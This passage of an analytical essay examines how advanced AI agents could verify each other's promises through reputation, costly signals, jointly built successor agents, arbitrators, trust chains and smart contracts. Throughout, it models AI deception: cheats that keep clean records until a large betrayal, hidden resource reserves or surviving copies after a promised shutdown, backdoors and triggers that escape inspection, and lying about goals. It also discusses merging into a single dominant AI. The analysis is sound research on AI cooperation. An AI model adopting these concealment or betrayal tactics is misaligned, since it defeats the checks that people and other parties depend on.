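Among people, reputation often replaces costly signals. Spence wrote about job seekers because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Agents that frequently deal with each other could instead rely on one another's records, as long as others can see who broke which promise.

A good reputation keeps B honest only if B has enough future deals to lose. Each deal is worth R − P = 2 more to B than no deal. With the standard payoffs, a betrayal gains B an extra T − R = 2 today, so B gains nothing overall by betraying if it expects at least one further deal on average. If a betrayal is worth 1,000, the extra gain is 997, and B has to expect about 500 further deals. Agents also expect fewer future deals as the stakes rise, which is one of Leskelä's reasons for doubting reputation, so reputation deters betrayal least when B would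 gain most from it.

A cheat that waits for such a betrayal has the same record as an honest agent until then. Suppose one agent in ten is a cheat, and half of the cheats are too impatient to wait. Once a long record has exposed the impatient ones, 5.3% of the remaining agents are cheats. Watching longer doesn't help A distinguish these patient cheats from honest agents.

A reader of Leskelä's post replied that the value of a good record should settle at some equilibrium. If honesty in small matters is weak evidence, fewer cheats will practise it, which makes it stronger evidence again. We can calculate this equilibrium for one small deal followed by a large one. A cheat that defects in the small deal gets 5 instead of 3, but loses its chance of a betrayal worth 1,000. If A trusts agents with a clean record with probability *x*, waiting is worth an extra 999*x* to the cheat. The cheat is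 indifferent when this equals the 2 it would gain by defecting in the small deal, so *x* is about 0.002. If A trusts clean records more often than about once in 500 cases, every cheat will keep a clean record, and A learns nothing from it. The reply is correct, but at high stakes the equilibrium is of little use to honest agents. They would get the large deal only about once in 500 times, unless cheats were so rare that A could trust everybody anyway.

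The same reader's suggestion to settle important outcomes through many small decisions would also help here. If the agents could divide a betrayal worth 1,000 into steps with the standard payoffs, B would need to expect only one further step at any time, rather than about 500.

But cooperation fails if A and B agree in advance on which step is the last. In that step, B has no future deals to protect, so it defects. A foresees this and defects too, which leaves nothing to protect in the step before, and so on back to the first. The agents can avoid this by leaving the end open, for example by continuing after each step with a probability of at least one half.

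Some decisions also can't be divided. If the first agent to finish a certain weapon can defeat all the others at once, finishing it is a single large step, even if many small ones led up to it. B could also keep every small promise while it grows stronger, until a single betrayal becomes worth 1,000 after all, so A would have to watch the balance of power as well as B's record.

### Signals between unlike minds

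To judge whether a signal separates honest agents from cheats, A has to know what it costs each of them. Humans can often guess this from their own experience. In an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how resolved the members thought a country was. The public also responded to both. These results show how humans interpret signals from other humans and may not apply to superintelligent machines.

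An agent that can restore itself from a backup risks little by putting its life in danger, and one that doesn't mind waiting loses little by a long delay. Spence counts psychological costs as part of the cost of a signal, but A may have no idea what B finds unpleasant. If B destroys its library, A can't tell whether this was a great sacrifice unless it knows whether B loves books. A would have to know B's goal to interpret the signal, and the goal is what B was trying to prove.

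Some signals also depend on a shared convention. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 works, and employers learn from many rounds of hiring whether theirs works. Two superintelligences that meet for the first time have no such history. The reader who replied to Leskelä imagined a world in which everybody understands constant lying about small matters as a sign of honest intentions about large ones. Once established, this convention could sustain itself. Humans find it hard to switch between honesty and lying, so their honesty in small matters is evidence of their honesty in large ones. An agent without that difficulty could lie about small matters and still be honest about large ones, or the reverse.

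Signals that change what B can do depend much less on B's feelings or values. If B scraps its only shipyard and would need ten years to build another, A gains ten years of warning whether or not B values peace or even has a concept of it.

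## Building a joint successor or a shared verifier

No matter how B signals its honesty, A still has to judge an agent that already exists, runs on its own machines and may have spent years preparing for the inspection. The two agents could instead build a new system together that either replaces them both or does the checking for them.

### Joint construction

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because of hidden information. If they merge, they have to keep the managers working for the owners for as long as the company lasts. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this ongoing problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to verify the new AI only while building it, which Dai thought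 much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running.

Tim Freeman proposed a one-sided version, in which A proves its code to B by building a new machine while B watches, handing over its resources to the machine and shutting down. If B also hands its resources to the same machine, the two agents merge:

1. A and B bargain until they agree on a program for the new agent.
2. They build a machine that runs this program, and each watches every stage.
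3. Each transfers its resources to the new agent.
4. A and B shut down.

Step 1 lets A and B tell from the program's text how it will behave, because they can choose a program that both know how to check. Step 2 shows them that this program is running. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to ensure that nothing else acts for either of them. No step guarantees that the new agent will stay the same, so its program needs a safe rule for how it may change, as any other agent's does.

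The new agent's program can remove the risk of handing over resources first. Suppose the agent cooperates if both sides have handed over their resources, and otherwise defects on behalf of the side that did. If A hands over and B doesn't, B faces a defector and gets at most 1, while A gets at least 1, which is what it would have had without a deal. If B hands over too, each gets 3, so B does better by handing over.

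B might hand over most of its resources and hide the rest, or keep a copy of itself that doesn't shut down. A can't rule this out, but a merger makes a small reserve less useful. Suppose A and B have 100 units each and B hides 10. After the merger, B has 10 units against the new agent's 190. The new agent also partly serves B's goal, which gives B less reason to fight it. The reserve is still dangerous if 10 units are enough for a weapon that could destroy the new agent.

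### What the new agent should want

The simplest goal for the new agent is a weighted sum of the two agents' utility functions, which measure how much each agent values every possible outcome. The new agent maximises *w*U_A + (1 − *w*)U_B, where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if both agents have the same beliefs, any policy that can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other maximises such a sum for some fixed *w*.

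*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that giving each agent's utility a fixed weight fails when the agents disagree about facts. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weight produces this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake. Above that range Alice gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and below it Bob does.

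Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change as the new agent learns. The agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the agent observes that the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight and gets the cake.

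The two are in effect betting their future influence on their predictions, and both like the bet because each expects to win. But the loser can lose nearly everything. If three independent observations at these odds all favour Alice, Bob is left with 1/730 of the total weight. Critch and Russell note that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. Joint construction has an advantage over a treaty here, because the loser has already given up its resources and shut down.

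Dai (2008) had noticed the trouble with differing beliefs earlier, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. In Dai's example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own, because the expected value of 2.7 is more than the dollar is worth. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. Trying one would then have an expected value of only 1.35, so the merged AI would leave the safe alone, and the two would therefore refuse to merge. Critch and Russell's rule avoids this because the new agent judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs.

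In Dai's other example, the AIs can agree on all the facts and still refuse to merge. One wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither cares about anything less. An agent that maximises the plain sum of these goals will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny, so the other AI won't merge. Dai concluded that merged AIs might have to depart from standard decision theory. A simpler remedy is for the new agent to choose the weights by coin toss, which gives each AI nearly an even chance. It should do this only after both have handed over their resources, because otherwise the loser would back out of the merger.

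The parties can also lie about what they want. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists honest reporting of goals and beliefs among the unsolved problems. With equal weights, if Bob claims a whole cake is worth 60 to him, giving him the cake scores 30 and splitting it scores 20, so he gets all of it.

A doesn't need to know B's true goal to protect itself, though. A can work out how well the proposed joint agent would serve A's goal, and refuse to merge if A would do better alone. B might win a larger share by lying, but this can't leave A worse off than with no deal, as long as A understands the design and has correctly judged how well it would do alone. The two agents still have to agree on the terms of the bargain, since merging only enforces them.

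### Is this the original problem again?

Critics of joint construction object that trusting the new agent is no easier than trusting B, because if A can't tell what B's network will do, there is no reason to expect that it can tell what a new network will do.

The main reply is that B controls its own hardware and has had time to hide things in it. Neither agent controls a neutral site or has had a chance to prepare it. The agents can also design the new program to be easy to check. They can require a proof for each critical part and jointly generate the random numbers used in any training, which prevents some of the backdoors that A couldn't have found in B.

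This reply addresses the worry about concealment better than the worry about competence. The new agent has to be capable enough to use and defend everything it receives. If A and B don't know how to build such an agent from parts they both understand, they will have to train an opaque network after all. And if B understands the design better than A does, B can notice a flaw that favours B and keep quiet. The design therefore can't safely be more complicated than the less capable agent can check.

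A and B must also trust the tools and materials, since a corrupted compiler or chip could compromise what they build. Each can bring its own instruments, and they can choose suppliers by lot. But both must be able to watch the same site, which is a serious obstacle for agents in different star systems.

B's goal may also be too entangled with the rest of its mind to copy into a new agent. Even if AIs with separable goals eventually win out, as Dai expects, that doesn't help two AIs whose goals aren't separable. Critch points out that goals are notoriously hard to specify explicitly, so the new agent would probably have to learn its goal from A and B. It might learn the wrong goal, and A and B would have shut down by the time anyone noticed.

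The two agents could avoid merging their goals by building a new agent with a narrower job, such as running all the shipyards and refusing orders for warships. The new agent is the gate from earlier sections, except that B no longer owns the machine it runs on.

In one online debate, a defender of joint construction compared the new agent to the United Nations, and a critic replied that the United Nations had never stopped a war. Even if the critic is right, the United Nations is a poor test of joint construction because its member states kept their armies.

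### An arbitrator stronger than its clients

If A and B would rather not merge, they could have a more capable system inspect them both. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä describes an arbitrator with vastly more computing power than any of its clients. It would judge whether an agent intends to keep a promise, but would not punish anyone. The clients would build it together so that none could secretly bias it, and would probably give it no other goals.

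Such an arbitrator could assess any promise its clients can state clearly, including complicated conditional ones. If it reported only its verdict, clients could let it read their code without revealing secrets to each other. Leskelä hopes it could follow some non-aggression rule, so that nobody could use it to make threats credible.

An arbitrator's extra computing power wouldn't help it find a cryptographic trigger, because B can make the key longer. The arbitrator also wouldn't know about machines that B hadn't declared. It therefore helps most when A has access to all the relevant evidence but isn't clever enough to interpret it.

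The arbitrator could also need too much computing power to be worthwhile. Suppose it needs ten times as much as each client keeps, and a client's earnings are proportional to what it keeps. Two clients would each have to give up 83% of their computing power, but with the standard payoffs they break even at two thirds. Five clients would break even, and 200 would give up less than 5% each. These shares wouldn't fall as the clients grew, because the arbitrator would have to grow with them.

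Leskelä doubts that the gains from deals would always justify using the arbitrator, but notes that the clients might need it only until they had made their most valuable agreements. In another proposal, a group of agents temporarily lends computing power to a program whose only task is to monitor a new member. Everyone can read the program's code.

Leskelä also considers an arbitrator with other goals, which might take on the job for its own security or profit. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues give reasons to be wary of such an arbitrator in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023). In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who sees both bids can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99. Similarly, a mediator that vouches for other agents' programs has a reason to take bribes,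 because no single agent can prove that it cheated.

### Trust through intermediaries

Agents might not need a central arbitrator if some of them already trust each other. In Leskelä's example, agents A and B can verify each other because they share many components, and B and C can do so because they share a history. A and C have neither advantage, but they can make an agreement through B. With more agents, such connections could form long chains.

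Errors add up along a chain. If each link is 90% reliable and failures are independent, A can rely on a chain of ten links under the standard payoffs, because it needs only a one-in-three chance that the agent at the other end is honest. If a betrayal would leave A with −100, it needs a chance of about 98.1%, and even two links that are each 99% reliable fall just short. Several separate chains to the same agent would help, unless they all pass through one intermediary or would all miss the same problem.

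The links may also support different promises. B might know how A reasons about almost anything because they share components, but know C only from small trades. If so, B can't vouch for C in a deal about weapons.

B will want something for its help. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula for dividing gains that rewards agents for connecting others. A deal between A and C is worth 2 to each of them, or 4 in total. If they need B to make the deal, the formula gives each of the three agents 4/3. But C could offer B more than 4/3 to vouch for a promise C means to break, since a successful betrayal is worth 4 more to C than no deal.

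### Automatic devices

A and B could also have a promise carried out by a mechanism too simple to have intentions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists contracts and hardware among the ways agents could commit themselves, along with reputation and delegation to a trusted third party.

A smart contract, for example, is a program that many independent computers run together, so that no single owner can change or stop it. A and B could each place a deposit under its control. The contract would return both deposits after a year, or destroy one if it received agreed evidence that the depositor had broken the promise. This helps settle who should hold collateral, at least for deposits that exist as entries in the contract's records.

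A smart contract can enforce precise conditions on digital messages, such as signatures, payments and deadlines. But it can't respond to B building a warship unless someone reports it. Sun and colleagues note that even a fully credible commitment can go wrong if its inputs don't reflect the state of the world.

They also distinguish contracts that require cryptographic proof of compliance from contracts that rely on monitoring and penalties. In 2023, most contracts relied on penalties, which are inadequate when a single breach can be very profitable. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from this kind of imbalance between penalty and profit.

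The computers' owners can also be a problem. Whoever decides the order in which the network processes messages can see what others are about to do and insert their own message just before or after. If B controlled most of the computers, the contract would give A little protection.

Automatic devices don't make bargains fair either. Sun and colleagues report that agents in earlier experiments could learn to propose contracts that gave themselves nearly all the gains from cooperation. Mutual cooperation yields A and B 6 in total, so if they can pay each other, the one who proposes the contract could take almost 5 and leave the other slightly more than 1.

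Leskelä points out that simple mechanisms adapt badly to unforeseen events. A reader of Leskelä's post suggested making them more flexible by having an agent use a blockchain (the shared record on which smart contracts run) to commit itself to using a particular neural network. A contract could then control the key to B's shipyards and approve an order only with a proof that the inspected network had accepted it. The network could handle complicated circumstances while the contract stayed simple. A would still have to inspect the network and make sure that the key actually controls the shipyards.

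### One power or many?

Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent that makes all the most important decisions. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might all adopt a common goal and have a trusted third party check that they had done so. In Dai's view, that process might stop at two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Building a joint successor doesn't require a third party, so it could continue until a single agent remained.

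Other powers might try to prevent this. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* argues that entrenched interests will oppose any process that threatens them, and that the prospect of a takeover by a single AI is therefore dangerous in itself. If two of ten equal powers merge, each of the other eight faces a rival twice its size. They might attack before the merger is complete, or rush into mergers of their own without properly checking the design. A and B could invite them all to join, but if they all accepted, only one power would be left.

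Leskelä doesn't count a world as multipolar if a central power punishes those who break agreements, but thinks independent agents could find an arbitrator more acceptable if it only verifies. A reader asked whether this arbitrator would be a singleton too, which depends partly on how its computing power compares with that of its clients. If it had ten times as much as each client, 20 clients together would have twice as much as the arbitrator and might be able to stop it if it went wrong. Five clients together would have half as much as the arbitrator, and might stay independent only because its program allowed it. Even a weaker arbitrator would have a lot of influence, since with the standard payoffs an agent it refused to approve would get 1 instead of 3.

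Chains of trust leave power spread among many agents, and smart contracts depend on it being spread. But many cooperating agents may become hard to distinguish from a single one. Dai conjectured that agents able to read each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, in which case we could regard them as one agent running on many machines.

Agents that want to stay separate could merge only part of what they control. If A and B hand their shipyards to a joint agent and keep everything else, each can still pursue its own goals and make its own alliances. But they would need another way to verify any promise that doesn't depend on the shipyards.
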